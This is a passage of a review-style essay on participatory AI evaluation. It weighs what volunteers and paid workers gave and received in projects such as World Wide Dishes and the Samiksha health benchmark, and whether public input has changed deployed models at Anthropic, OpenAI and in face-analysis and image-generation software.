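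How much a false hope harms people also depends on what they would otherwise have done. The blind participants might have spent the hour on their campaign for accessible technology instead.

### What do researchers owe a host community?

Even with perfectly honest consent forms, a community could do badly out of research. Ethicists have argued about this mainly in connection with drug trials in poorer countries. Under the principle of reasonable availability, a sponsor that develops a successful drug should make it reasonably available to the population that helped to test it. Participants in a 2001 conference on such research proposed an alternative, fair benefits, in the journal *Science* the following year. A summary published alongside Churchill and Nelson's article lists what a fair package would include:

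- benefits to participants during the research
- benefits to the wider population during the research
- benefits to the population afterwards
- a collaborative partnership with the population
- openness about benefit agreements, and consultation with the community

Reasonable availability is appealing because people get the drug they took risks to test. But they get nothing if the drug fails, or if the study was too early to produce one. A fair-benefits package can include training or a clinic, which are useful whatever the trial finds. However, a poor community that must negotiate its package with a large company may have to settle for very little.

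Dalal and colleagues imagine a case in which reasonable availability would help. Thuy, a Vietnamese cultural activist, labels photographs for a technology company in return for a single payment. The company improves its image generator and puts it behind a paywall, so her community must pay to use a model that its own members improved. Free access would solve that problem, but it would not help the participants from Kerala, who have no improved model to use. An evaluation produces a measure and often doesn't lead to a product, so fair benefits is the better guide. Access to any improved model can be one item in the package.

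### The chain of conditions

A better model reaches the people who helped evaluate it only if five conditions are met in turn. Dalal and colleagues discuss obstacles to the later ones, such as subscription fees, unreliable internet connections and inaccessible interfaces. They also point out that researchers don't always know how to use community feedback to improve a model. The probabilities in the table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

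| Condition | How it could fail | Illustrative probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measure is valid | The rubric leaves out what the community cares about | Assumed met | 1 |
| A developer adopts it | Nobody with access to a model uses the results | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The fix works | Retraining or filtering doesn't improve the pictures | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| The fix ships and lasts | The company drops it, or the next version loses it | 0.6 | 0.09 |
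| Participants can reach the result | They can't afford the model or operate it | 0.5 | 0.045 |

Each probability is conditional on everything above it. The 0.5 for a working fix, for example, is the chance of success once a valid measure exists and a developer has adopted it. The probability of completing the chain is therefore the product:

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.045

That is about one chance in 22, although no single step looks hopeless. If a developer's written commitment raised the chance of adoption to 0.9, the overall probability would triple to 0.135. If all four probabilities were 0.8, it would be about 0.41.

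Calculations like this can easily mislead, because anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into more steps and guessing low for each one. A developer that has adopted a rubric may also be much more likely than average to release the fix, and the later probabilities should reflect that.

The chain also describes only one way that pictures could improve. Another developer might use the rubric, or models might improve without it. GPT Image-1 already drew most guide canes acceptably before Johnson and colleagues published their criteria. Blind users can enjoy those pictures, but the improvement didn't result from the workshops.

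A promised payment takes far fewer steps. The participant turns up and the organiser pays. If a £50 payment has a 98% chance of arriving, its expected value is £49. With a 4.5% chance of a better model, the improvement would have to be worth about £1,090 to that one participant to match it, and few people would value better pictures of canes that highly.

The same odds can still justify the research. If the improvement would be worth £5 to each of 10,000 blind people, and each had a 4.5% chance of receiving it, the expected gain across the community would be £2,250. An organiser could reasonably run a workshop for that expected gain, even though no participant should count on benefiting.

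Participants can reasonably expect a benefit when the people promising it control whether participants receive it, as organisers do with payment. To say that participants can reasonably expect a better model, practitioners would need a developer's commitment to improve it or a record of earlier evaluations that led to lasting changes.

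## What have participants given and received so far?

Payment is the easiest return for an organiser to guarantee, but some projects have no money to offer. World Wide Dishes is an unusually well-documented example. In April 2024, volunteers sent in descriptions of dishes from around the world so that researchers could test AI models' knowledge of food and their pictures of it. *The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) presents the resulting dataset of 765 dishes from 106 countries and the tests run with it. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes the work behind the dataset, mostly from the organisers' recollections.

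### The work behind World Wide Dishes

Contributors filled in an online form for each dish, giving its local name, region and ingredients, when people eat it and with what utensils, and a photograph if they had one. Some realised that they didn't know how to cook food they had grown up with, and phoned their mothers or sisters. One Cameroonian contributor could find little online about certain dishes and asked their mother and grandmother instead. These relatives also contributed knowledge, though they probably aren't included in the project's count of participants. Published counts also differ. Hall and colleagues report more than 170 contributors and ambassadors in their text and 162 in an appendix, while Magomere and colleagues report 201 contributors.

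The ambassadors, who came from the regions they covered, filled in forms, recruited people, ran WhatsApp groups and focus groups, translated, and checked entries. When contributors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo couldn't get online, an ambassador entered their dishes for them. Posts on social media brought in few entries, so ambassadors individually approached people they knew. The 12 core organisers also served as ambassadors, and most of them spent between seven months and a year on the project.

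Some of this effort was wasted. Many contributors uploaded photographs from the internet that the project had no right to publish. Ambassadors held regular sessions to explain image licences, but the organisers still had to delete submissions of unclear origin.

In a second round of unpaid work, 52 volunteers, some of whom had also submitted dishes, judged pictures that three image generators had made of food from five African countries and the United States. They filled in a questionnaire for each picture. Reviewers judged an average of 64 pictures each in Kenya and 303 in Nigeria, which had only four reviewers. Even at a minute per picture, 303 pictures would take about five hours.

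### What the volunteers received

Neither contributors nor ambassadors received any money. The organisers say they would have preferred to pay but lacked the funds, and that paying people in so many countries would have been difficult. They intend to pay contributors if the project expands.

Participants received credit instead. The published papers list everyone who agreed to be named, with ambassadors first as "distinguished contributors". The organisers became authors and invited people who had done exceptional work during data collection to join them, but they had not advertised authorship as a reward. Authorship can help a researcher get jobs and funding. A line in an appendix is probably worth much less to a contributor outside research, though some may have been proud to see it.

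Participants also influenced how the project ran. After focus groups, the organisers added questions that contributors thought important for understanding their dishes. Ambassadors pressed for a website that would work on phones with slow connections, and 62% of contributors used a phone.

The ambassadors also got the consent form changed. During testing, they pointed out that contributors could read the translated form but not understand it, partly because terms such as "cookies" needed explaining. The organisers worked with the ambassadors on a short version that covered the purpose, procedures and privacy protections and linked to the full text. In the full form, the organisers explained that researchers and developers could use the dataset to find weaknesses in their models, but did not promise that anyone would fix those weaknesses.

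Contributors now have much less influence over what happens to the dataset. Hall and colleagues write that "this data belongs to those who added to it", but others can download it. The organisers let contributors withdraw their entries, within limits set in advance, and forbid people to use the data to develop prompts for generating training data. Neither measure gives a contributor much practical power over a company that already has a copy. When the dataset was released in June 2024, nobody had used it beyond the original paper.

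### Why people volunteered

According to the ambassadors, many contributors wanted AI systems that worked for them and wanted Africans to help build those systems. Ambassadors had encouraged this by showing people how poorly existing systems represented their food. The organisers also wondered whether contributors were acting on ubuntu, a philosophy of unity and shared family responsibility found in many African cultures, or whether they felt urgency because they were increasingly aware of being left out of AI.

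These explanations come from nine organisers who recruited contributors. Several months after the data collection, they wrote or recorded reflections in response to prompts, such as why they thought contributors had engaged with them. They passed on some contributors' remarks but did not survey contributors about their motives. Contributors who took part mainly as a favour to an organiser who was a friend might not have told the organiser so.

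Some ambassadors were uneasy about asking friends and family to work for free, so they chose carefully whom to approach. One had organised free AI classes in Lagos for more than six years, and hoped that the trust this had built reassured people that nobody was taking advantage of them. But such trust can also make a request hard to refuse. Hall and colleagues also worry about presenting the choice as "participate or be excluded", since a better dataset is unlikely to undo centuries of discrimination.

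### A health chatbot benchmark in India

A project in India paid some of its participants but not others. Between June and August 2025, researchers from Microsoft Research India, the data company Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public involvement in AI, built Samiksha, a test of how well chatbots answer health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, 2026).

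The researchers first interviewed representatives of five civil society organisations that work on health, four of which had already deployed chatbots. The organisations said people ask about topics such as tuberculosis, menstruation and high-risk pregnancies. They wanted chatbots to ask for missing details, use familiar language, and recognise that patients often make decisions with their families. One said its chatbot had failed to catch on because health workers preferred to ask colleagues or search the web. Two shared questions that users had sent to their chatbots, with the users' consent.

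The researchers turned this advice into eight main topics and four scoring criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Fifteen paid data workers, five for each language, then wrote 810 questions on these topics. One asked in Malayalam whether she could have a normal delivery six years after a Caesarean. Another asked in Hindi what to do when older women at home recommended breastfeeding immediately after birth but hospital doctors prevented it. The workers drew on their own concerns. The researchers allowed them to skip topics and told them to leave out personal information.

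A group of 23 workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, then judged answers from three AI models. They rated each answer on the four criteria, recorded a voice note explaining each rating, and separately chose which of two answers they preferred. Two AI models also scored the answers and gave nearly all of them high marks. These automated judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other, but each judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the human ratings. Inconsistency among the workers may explain part of that gap, but Hamna and colleagues also found that people penalised missing information and subtle errors that the automated judges tended to overlook. The workers therefore gave the researchers information that they could not have got from those two judges.

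Workers earned 10 rupees for each question they wrote or adapted and 20 rupees for each evaluation task. A typical worker in the first stage wrote about 50 questions and adapted about 50 more, earning roughly 1,000 rupees. That is twice the value of the voucher for a two-hour workshop on snake boats or drums. Whether it was good pay depends on how long each question took. The workers were used to transcription and translation, and at first they found it hard to invent questions without rigid guidelines.

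The five organisations received no payment. The researchers kept the interviews short because the organisations had little time, and found that a few sessions of about an hour were manageable. As the project grows, they plan to work out how to compensate organisations and to offer paid work to experts in the organisations' networks. They also want organisations to review future topics, questions and scoring rules. In the acknowledgements, they name all five organisations and thank the other participants as a group.

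Unpaid participants can also lose more when part of a project fails. The data workers adapted 260 questions from chatbot logs into each of the three languages, but the researchers excluded these questions from the final evaluation because many made little sense outside the original conversation. The workers still earned 10 rupees per question, but the organisations that supplied the logs got nothing for them.

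In principle, the four organisations with chatbots could use the findings to choose a better model or check their own answers. Hamna and colleagues don't report that any of them has done so.

### Distress and the burden of explaining

Taking part can expose people to disturbing material as well as take up their time. Reviewers for World Wide Dishes described 31.5% of the pictures of Nigerian food as disturbing, averaged across the three generators, compared with 3.1% for American food. There were only four Nigerian reviewers, so each saw roughly 100 disturbing pictures on average. Reviewers decided for themselves what "disturbing" meant, and many of the pictures showed food that looked rotten or inedible, which may be less upsetting than a demeaning picture of a person. But some pictures also included people nobody had asked for, and reviewers found some of these frightening or offensive.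 The organisers had not expected the names of dishes to produce such images, and introduced support and content warnings only after reviewers reported them.

Dalal and colleagues point out that many participatory projects carry a similar risk. Practitioners can remove the worst pictures first, as the Community Scorers team did, but somebody has to look at them to do that. If a project is meant to find out how offensive a model can be, removing them also defeats its purpose.

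Having to explain one's own life is another burden on participants. Pierre, Crooks and colleagues (2021) argue in *Getting Ourselves Together* that projects in which researchers and communities gather data together can place "epistemic burdens" on minoritised or racialised groups, even when the projects aim at social justice. Hall and colleagues use the term for the work of producing data about one's lived experience. A blind person might happily spend an hour telling one research team how she uses a cane. If several other teams later ask her the same questions, each request will look small to the team making it, but she will have to repeat the explanation every time.

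Pierre and colleagues want researchers to examine the power dynamics of research itself rather than keep proposing design solutions to community problems. A more modest step would be to reuse what communities have already explained. Hall and colleagues advise researchers to look for existing community-led projects before starting a new one. Reusing published rubrics or datasets could also spare people some repetition, provided the original participants agreed to this.

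### Skills, contacts and other gains

Most of the evidence that participants gain from taking part is anecdotal. Contributors to World Wide Dishes learned about family recipes, and an Egyptian organiser became interested enough in the history of her country's food to attend a talk by local experts. The Indian data workers received training and individual tutoring in a new kind of task. Neither project measured whether participants later used what they had learned.

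Better evidence comes from participatory design, an older field in which people help design technology they may later use. Even there, Bossen, Dindler and Iversen found in *Impediments to user gains* that few studies had looked at what users gained.

Bossen, Dindler and Iversen, in *User gains and PD aims*, interviewed pupils, teachers, administrators and consultants roughly three years after a design project in Danish primary schools had ended. Ideas from the project had spread within the organisation and through contacts between people in different organisations and project groups. Participants' gains were related to their activity in these networks. Waiting three years let the researchers see what had lasted, but by then participants may have found it harder to separate the project's effects from those of other events.

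Their museum study is less encouraging. The project aimed to develop technology for more engaging museum visits. In ten interviews afterwards, participants reported many frustrations with the process, even though experienced practitioners had run it using established methods.

Garde and van der Voort, in *Participants' view on personal gains and PD process*, also complain that little research tests whether participants benefit. They asked participants in a large healthcare project what they had gained and found most of the benefits that earlier researchers had predicted, although individual benefits were difficult to assess. Because the results rely on participants' perceptions, they are better evidence that people felt they had gained than that their skills or working lives had improved.

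These findings may not carry over to AI evaluation. A teacher who helps redesign something in her own school can see the result every day and keep working with the people she met. Someone who attends one online workshop about canes may never meet the other participants, and the researchers may live in another country. Ambassadors and organisation leads have a better chance of making useful contacts because they work with a team for weeks or months.

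Nobody seems to have repeated the Danish school study with people who helped to evaluate AI models. The World Wide Dishes reflections came from organisers. The Indian researchers surveyed their data workers, but the feedback they report is about how difficult the tasks were. Dalal and colleagues say that participation in AI is usually a one-time consultation, which may be one reason for the lack of follow-up. A useful study would contact ordinary contributors, including those who dropped out, a year or more later and ask what they had gained and whether they would take part again.

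The table adds the cane and drum workshops and the Community Scorers project for comparison. The disability organisations in Community Scorers had the strongest terms, but they also took on months of work.

| Project and participants | Work asked | Payment | Credit | Control over the output | Documented change in a deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Wide Dishes, contributors | Describe dishes and share photographs | None | Named in the papers if they agreed | Could withdraw entries within set limits; the dataset is open | None reported |
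| World Wide Dishes, ambassadors | Recruit, translate, support contributors and check entries | None | Named as distinguished contributors; some became authors | Helped to shape the form; the dataset is open | None reported |
| Samiksha, civil society organisations | Interviews and follow-ups; two shared user questions | None; a compensation structure is planned | Named in the acknowledgements | None reported | None reported |
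| Samiksha, data workers | Write and adapt questions, judge answers | 10 or 20 rupees per task | Thanked as a group | None reported | None reported |
| Cane and drum workshops, participants | One session of 45 minutes to two hours | £75 in the UK, a 500-rupee voucher in India | Anonymous quotations | None reported | None reported |
| Community Scorers, disability organisations | Three months of collecting photographs, then rating images | Financial support under a contract | Licensors of their own photographs | Control access to the photographs; the ratings are public | None reported |

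## Has input from participants changed the models people use?

None of the projects in that table reports a change to a deployed model, so any evidence that participation changes models must come from elsewhere. The best-documented improvement followed a 2018 audit of face-analysis software, but the auditors tested photographs and did not consult the people in them. Anthropic and OpenAI each say that public input changed the written rules for their models. Nobody has traced an improvement in how models depict disabled people to participation.

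How far to believe a claim of uptake depends on what outsiders can check. Three grades are enough for the cases so far:

- **Weak:** the developer says that people's input changed a rule or a model, and outsiders have to take its word for it.
- **Moderate:** outsiders can also see what changed, for example by comparing the old and new wording of a rule.
- **Strong:** someone outside the company also measured the released model before and after the change, and other explanations for the difference look unlikely.

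### An audit that named the companies

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Their test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contained photographs of members of parliament, fairly evenly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper, *Gender Shades*, to IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii in December 2017, leaving out the companies' names. They published it with the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its program 66 days after receiving the paper, and the other two companies took just over six months. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added programs from Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference between a program's highest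 and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
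| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

The three named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once also pressured each to keep up with the others.

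Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had missed, are not a proper control group, so the re-audit can't show how much the named companies would have improved anyway. Nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's programs in 2017, so they could have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. The researchers also didn't choose the two companies at random. They chose Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*.

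A better score on this test also doesn't guarantee fairer software in general. A company could use the published paper to rebuild the benchmark and tune its program to it. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

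Companies' own figures need checking too. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but it had counted only results with a confidence score of at least 99%. The rate in the re-audit was 16.97%.

To address the weaknesses the audit had exposed, IBM assembled a dataset of faces from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The people who uploaded the photographs didn't know about this use, so they could not have agreed to it.

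Even with these doubts, this is the only case that comes close to a strong grade. Outsiders measured the released products twice, and two of the companies acknowledged the audit. But it is evidence for public auditing rather than participation, because the members of parliament had no say in what the test measured or what happened afterwards. The rubrics for canes and drums could be used for a similar audit if someone reapplied them to newer image generators from the same companies and published the results with the companies named.

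### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic has the most direct claim that ordinary people's views reached a commercial model. In 2023, it and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 American adults what rules an AI system should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements online and could add their own. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a list of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic's staff had already written.

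The researchers then trained a model on the public's constitution. In this training, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and further training rewards the answers that fit them better. The public's model did about as well at language and mathematics as a similar model trained on Anthropic's own list, and it showed less social bias on a standard test. This is good evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour, because the two models differed mainly in their principles. However, both were research models, and customers never used the public's version.

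A small part of the project did reach customers. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research encouraging respect for disability rights. Claude's constitution already contained dozens of other principles, and Anthropic did not publish a comparison of Claude 3 with and without the new one. The principle may have made the model's answers noticeably better for disabled users or hardly changed them. This case gets a weak grade because we have only Anthropic's word that the principle came from the public, and there is no public test of whether it changed the model.

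The disability principle also lasted 22 months at most as a separate rule. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a new constitution, a long explanation of how it wants Claude to think and behave. It lists fair and equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups among the values that Claude should weigh. These are broader than disability rights, and a reader can't tell whether the 2023 participants influenced them.

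### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI has published more detail about how it turned public input into rules. Its equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of just over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All participants could read English, but they could write comments in their own language.

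Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from a chatbot. Without reading the Model Spec, they ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a version of its GPT-5 model rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

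The 80% figure is only indirect evidence that people agree with the Spec. The ranking model may have matched participants partly because its earlier training included data on human preferences. The figure's meaning also depends on how OpenAI counted agreement. If it compared the order of each pair of answers, two unrelated rankings would agree about half the time. Participants disagreed with the model mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

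OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, an AI model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that made the ranking model agree more with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals. The company acknowledges that it did not ask participants whether the final versions matched what they had meant.

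OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, gives one example of each possible outcome:

- **Adopted:** The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content". The new one allows political content written for a broad or unspecified audience, and makes clear that this includes content about a particular politician or party. Both versions forbid content that exploits the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate people.
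- **Deferred:** Many participants wanted models to be able to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already said that it intended to allow this, but it wanted to do more work on safeguards first.
- **Refused:** Many participants also wanted more political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI turned this down because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.

In these examples, OpenAI accepted a clarification of an existing rule and held back the two changes that would have let its models do more. Participants who hoped to widen what the models would do therefore had less influence than the 80% figure might suggest. OpenAI may still have been right to hold those changes back, because participants had judged one answer at a time and nobody had asked them to consider what might happen if a campaign sent a million personalised messages.

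The political-content rule gets a moderate grade because anyone can compare its wording before and after the change, though the link to the survey rests on OpenAI's account. The company published its results before updating the Spec, so they include no test of whether its models behaved differently afterward. Outsiders could attempt one, since OpenAI released the participants' responses, by giving the same prompts to models from before and after the change and asking new participants which answers they prefer.

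It is harder to say whether the change has lasted. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the Spec around five values, such as honesty and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also adjusted some of its models' default behaviour and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar" overall. The rule about political content isn't a matter of style, so it has probably survived in some form, but his overall comparison doesn't show whether the wording that came out of the survey is still there.

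In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI listed collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback it was still investing in.

The Anthropic and OpenAI projects both concern rules for a model's behaviour, not cultural depiction. A principle about disability rights may affect how a chatbot talks to a blind person, but it doesn't describe what a guide cane looks like. Both companies also consulted the general public, and a sample of 1,000 people from 19 countries is unlikely to include anyone who can identify errors in a picture of a snake boat.

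### How image generators depict disabled people

The largest recent test of how image generators depict disability is INCLUDE-BENCH. In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) wrote 352 prompts, such as "Photo of a disabled Person at a museum", and had 17 generators each make 20 pictures per prompt, or 119,680 in total. Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini were commercial products, and the rest were open models. Some of the open models are several years old, so the average results may be worse than what people get from the best products today.

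The researchers used software to sort the pictures into ten similar-looking groups, and an AI model to caption them. From the shares that Lichtenberg and colleagues report, about 73% of the pictures of a "disabled" person fell into two groups where "wheelchair" was among the most common words in the captions. Another group, in which "blindfold" was a common word, contained about 35% of the pictures of a "blind" person.

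The pictures were also skewed by age and race. The table shows how often each kind of person appeared when the prompt mentioned a disability, relative to when it didn't. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Person in the picture | "Disabled" | "Blind" | "Mobility impaired" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older white woman | 11.40 | 5.45 | 19.62 |
| Older white man | 7.50 | 7.19 | 9.37 |
| Young white woman | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
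| Young Asian man | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

Some of this skew could be accurate, since older people are more likely to be disabled. The ratios compare the generators' pictures of disabled people only with their pictures of people in general, so they don't show how far the pictures differ from the real population. Even so, a young Asian man who uses a wheelchair would rarely see anyone like himself in these pictures.

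CLIPScore, a standard automatic score for how well an image matches its text, could make the problem worse. It agreed poorly with disability communities' ratings and was highest for the two wheelchair groups, at 0.24 and 0.22, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the other eight groups. A developer who used it to choose the best pictures of disabled people would therefore tend to choose ones with wheelchairs.

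AI models did all the captioning and labelling for INCLUDE-BENCH, and no disabled people checked the results. Lichtenberg and colleagues acknowledge that these models introduce their own biases, and they plan an evaluation centred on disabled people. The benchmark also leaves out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because these are harder to see in a picture.

*Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* comes closer to examining the effect of a developer's efforts. It compares Stable Diffusion XL, whose developer did relatively little to filter its training data, with DALL·E 3, for which OpenAI filtered the data, blocked some requests and tried to make depictions of people more diverse. The researchers generated 100 images per prompt with each model in July 2025, when both models were already old.

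The researchers measured how similar each model's pictures of "a person with a disability" were to its pictures of people with particular disabilities, on a scale where 1 means identical. For Stable Diffusion XL, the similarity was 0.90 for mobility impairment, 0.81 for blindness and 0.82 for deafness. The figures for DALL·E 3 were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.79. Both models tended to depict disability as mobility impairment, but the tendency was weaker in DALL·E 3.

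Automatic analysis and human judges disagreed about which model produced more negative pictures of people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder. The automatic analysis rated the overall mood as negative in 99% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures and 88% of DALL·E 3's. When three people compared pairs of pictures, they picked DALL·E 3's as the more negative one in 66 of 93 judgements. The researchers hadn't checked whether any of the three was disabled. The two models differ in many ways besides OpenAI's precautions, so the study can't show what those precautions achieved. It also doesn't link any of them to participation.

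### What would show that participation helped

Neither study follows the same company's products over time, so they can't show whether depictions of disability are improving, let alone why. GPT Image-1 was already drawing good guide canes before the cane rubric was published, and the Community Scorers have filtered pictures only in a simulation. So there is no documented case in which community members defined good depiction, a developer used their definition, and the deployed model then depicted their community better.

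A convincing test would have to separate the effect of participation from the general progress of image generators. Suppose that a developer adopted the rubric for the Mridangam, and the share of acceptable drum pictures rose from 10% to 60%. This would look like a great success for the people from Tamil Nadu who helped to write it. But suppose also that pictures of a similar drum, for which nobody had written a rubric, improved from 10% to 55% over the same period. The best estimate of the rubric's effect would then be:

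(60 − 10) − (55 − 10) = 5 percentage points

These numbers are invented. A real test would need several objects of each kind, because any two drums might differ for other reasons. The developer would also have to say when it started using the rubric, so that testers would know which version of the model to use as the baseline.

### How many projects document their influence?

These few cases might be unrepresentative, and participation might often change AI systems in ways that attract less attention. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) describes the broadest collection of examples, an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects. The atlas includes only projects with a documented way for affected people or front-line workers to influence decisions, and excludes those that only tested a system on users.

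The atlas records the stages at which people took part. Many projects appear under more than one stage, so the counts for each stage add up to more than 131.

| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| Deciding what problem to work on | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

Participation in evaluation is more than three times as common as participation in training, so people usually take part at stages where someone else must act before the model changes. Their evaluations may still have an effect, since a developer could retrain its model in response to the results without involving participants again.

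The atlas can't show how often participants change a decision, because Mushkani doesn't report how many projects had such a change, or in how many an outsider confirmed it. He grades the evidence for each project, and 98 of the 131 received an A, but the grades reflect how well public sources document the project. A project with thorough records of its workshops could get an A even if the workshops changed nothing. He notes that evidence of influence tends to be a narrative, which is difficult to verify.

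The atlas is also a poor guide to commercial foundation models. Mushkani focused on public, civic and humanitarian projects and searched mainly in English and German. He warns against treating the atlas as a census, because projects with public records are easier to find than equally important local ones.

Mushkani proposes that every entry state at least who took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced and how their input became a decision. For the cane workshops, someone could fill in all of this for the rubric, down to the individual criteria, but could not yet enter anything for any image generator.

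## Why does the developer keep the final decision?

Anyone can use the guide cane rubric to find where an image generator goes wrong, but only people with access to the generator can change it. For the best-known products, those people work for a handful of companies. Interviews with company staff suggest that they often have little time, money or incentive to act on what a community tells them.

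### The participatory ceiling

Suresh and colleagues reviewed how outsiders had been able to influence foundation models by early 2024. The methods included ratings used in training, public votes on rules, red teaming (in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave) and projects in particular fields, such as maternal health. Most only consulted people or, at best, let them deliberate over a few choices. Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling", and argue that a community cannot meaningfully shape a model that is meant to work for almost everyone.

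One reason is that companies control the models. Their managers answer to shareholders, and large technology firms have stressed that they are not liable for what individuals do with their products, so they have less reason to look for harms with the people affected. Working with an advocacy group is also risky for a company, because the group may later criticise it in public.

The other cause is that the models are general, while participants know most about particular places and tasks. Suresh and colleagues imagine asking a high-school teacher whether it matters more for a language model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. She could contribute far more if asked about an AI tutor in her own classroom. A general model also has to serve communities that want different things, such as the British and Kenyan participants with their different standards for pictures of braille devices.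 If a prompt mentions neither country, somebody has to choose between those standards.

Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that this problem would remain if a university or an open-source project ran the model. But it matters much more for some requests than others. Drawing a guide cane with a straight handle takes nothing away from any other community, so a developer can't blame generality for getting it wrong, and the company's priorities are the more likely obstacle.

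### Three layers and a medical transcription tool

Suresh and colleagues propose that communities seek more of their influence closer to where people use a model. They describe three layers and illustrate them with a tool that transcribes doctor-patient conversations and summarises them for the medical record. Such a tool may misunderstand some dialects and accents, and a single clinic is unlikely to have enough recordings to fix that.

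| Layer | What it contains | In the transcription example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The general model | A model trained on broad data | The developer |
| Subfloor | Data, tools and rules shared across one field | Patient organisations pool recordings, adapt a speech model to more dialects and check it for risks to their communities | Mainly the patient organisations |
| Surface | One use in one place | A clinic decides whether it wants the tool and how patients can opt out | The clinic, with its staff and patients |

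The subfloor spares each clinic from repeating the same work, and the surface gives people a real chance to refuse. But the example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show that patient organisations could find the money and staff to do this.

If they could, they would avoid much of the problem, because what matters to a patient is the tool the clinic uses, and the clinic controls that. Some of the problem would only shift elsewhere. The adapted model would inherit faults from the foundation model, and it is unclear who would be responsible for the resulting harm. The patient organisations would also have to settle priorities among many communities. Suresh and colleagues warn that a subfloor with a very broad remit could become another centre of power. *Participatory AI* (2025), which studied creative workers, concludes that without collective structures, gains from participation remain "dependent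 on the goodwill of platform providers".

Acting at the surface layer does much less to improve how people are depicted. Johnson and colleagues place their workshops at this layer because the workshops concern particular communities and objects, but the participants controlled no tool of their own. An organisation of blind people could build an image generator that filters out badly drawn canes, but only its members would get better pictures. Everyone else would still get whatever their usual product draws, and representational harm comes largely from pictures that other people make and see.

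A business like the imaginary media company in the British workshops would be a more useful place to apply the rubric. It could license a general model, check the pictures against the rubric, and withhold any that show a crooked cane. This would help the company's users without changing the underlying model, but the company would then have the final decision.

A subfloor can also put pressure on the developer. In another hypothetical case, Suresh and colleagues suggest that publishers and writers could act together, perhaps through a union, to demand payment for articles used in training. They would have some bargaining power because developers want the articles and publishers can assert copyright. Participants who helped write a rubric have much less to bargain with once the rubric is public.

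### What people in commercial labs say

For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked in commercial AI labs, and three were outside experts on participation. Interviewees mentioned consultation more than any other method. It was generally with specialists in fields such as law or health rather than members of the public, and usually to get feedback on a product's design or usability. The Ada Lovelace Institute's longer report on the same interviews, also titled *Going public* (2023), lists 19 methods that interviewees named, many of which they had only heard of. One practitioner said that outside specialists usually sign a confidentiality agreement and that the company owns what they produce together.

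Interviewees described several obstacles:

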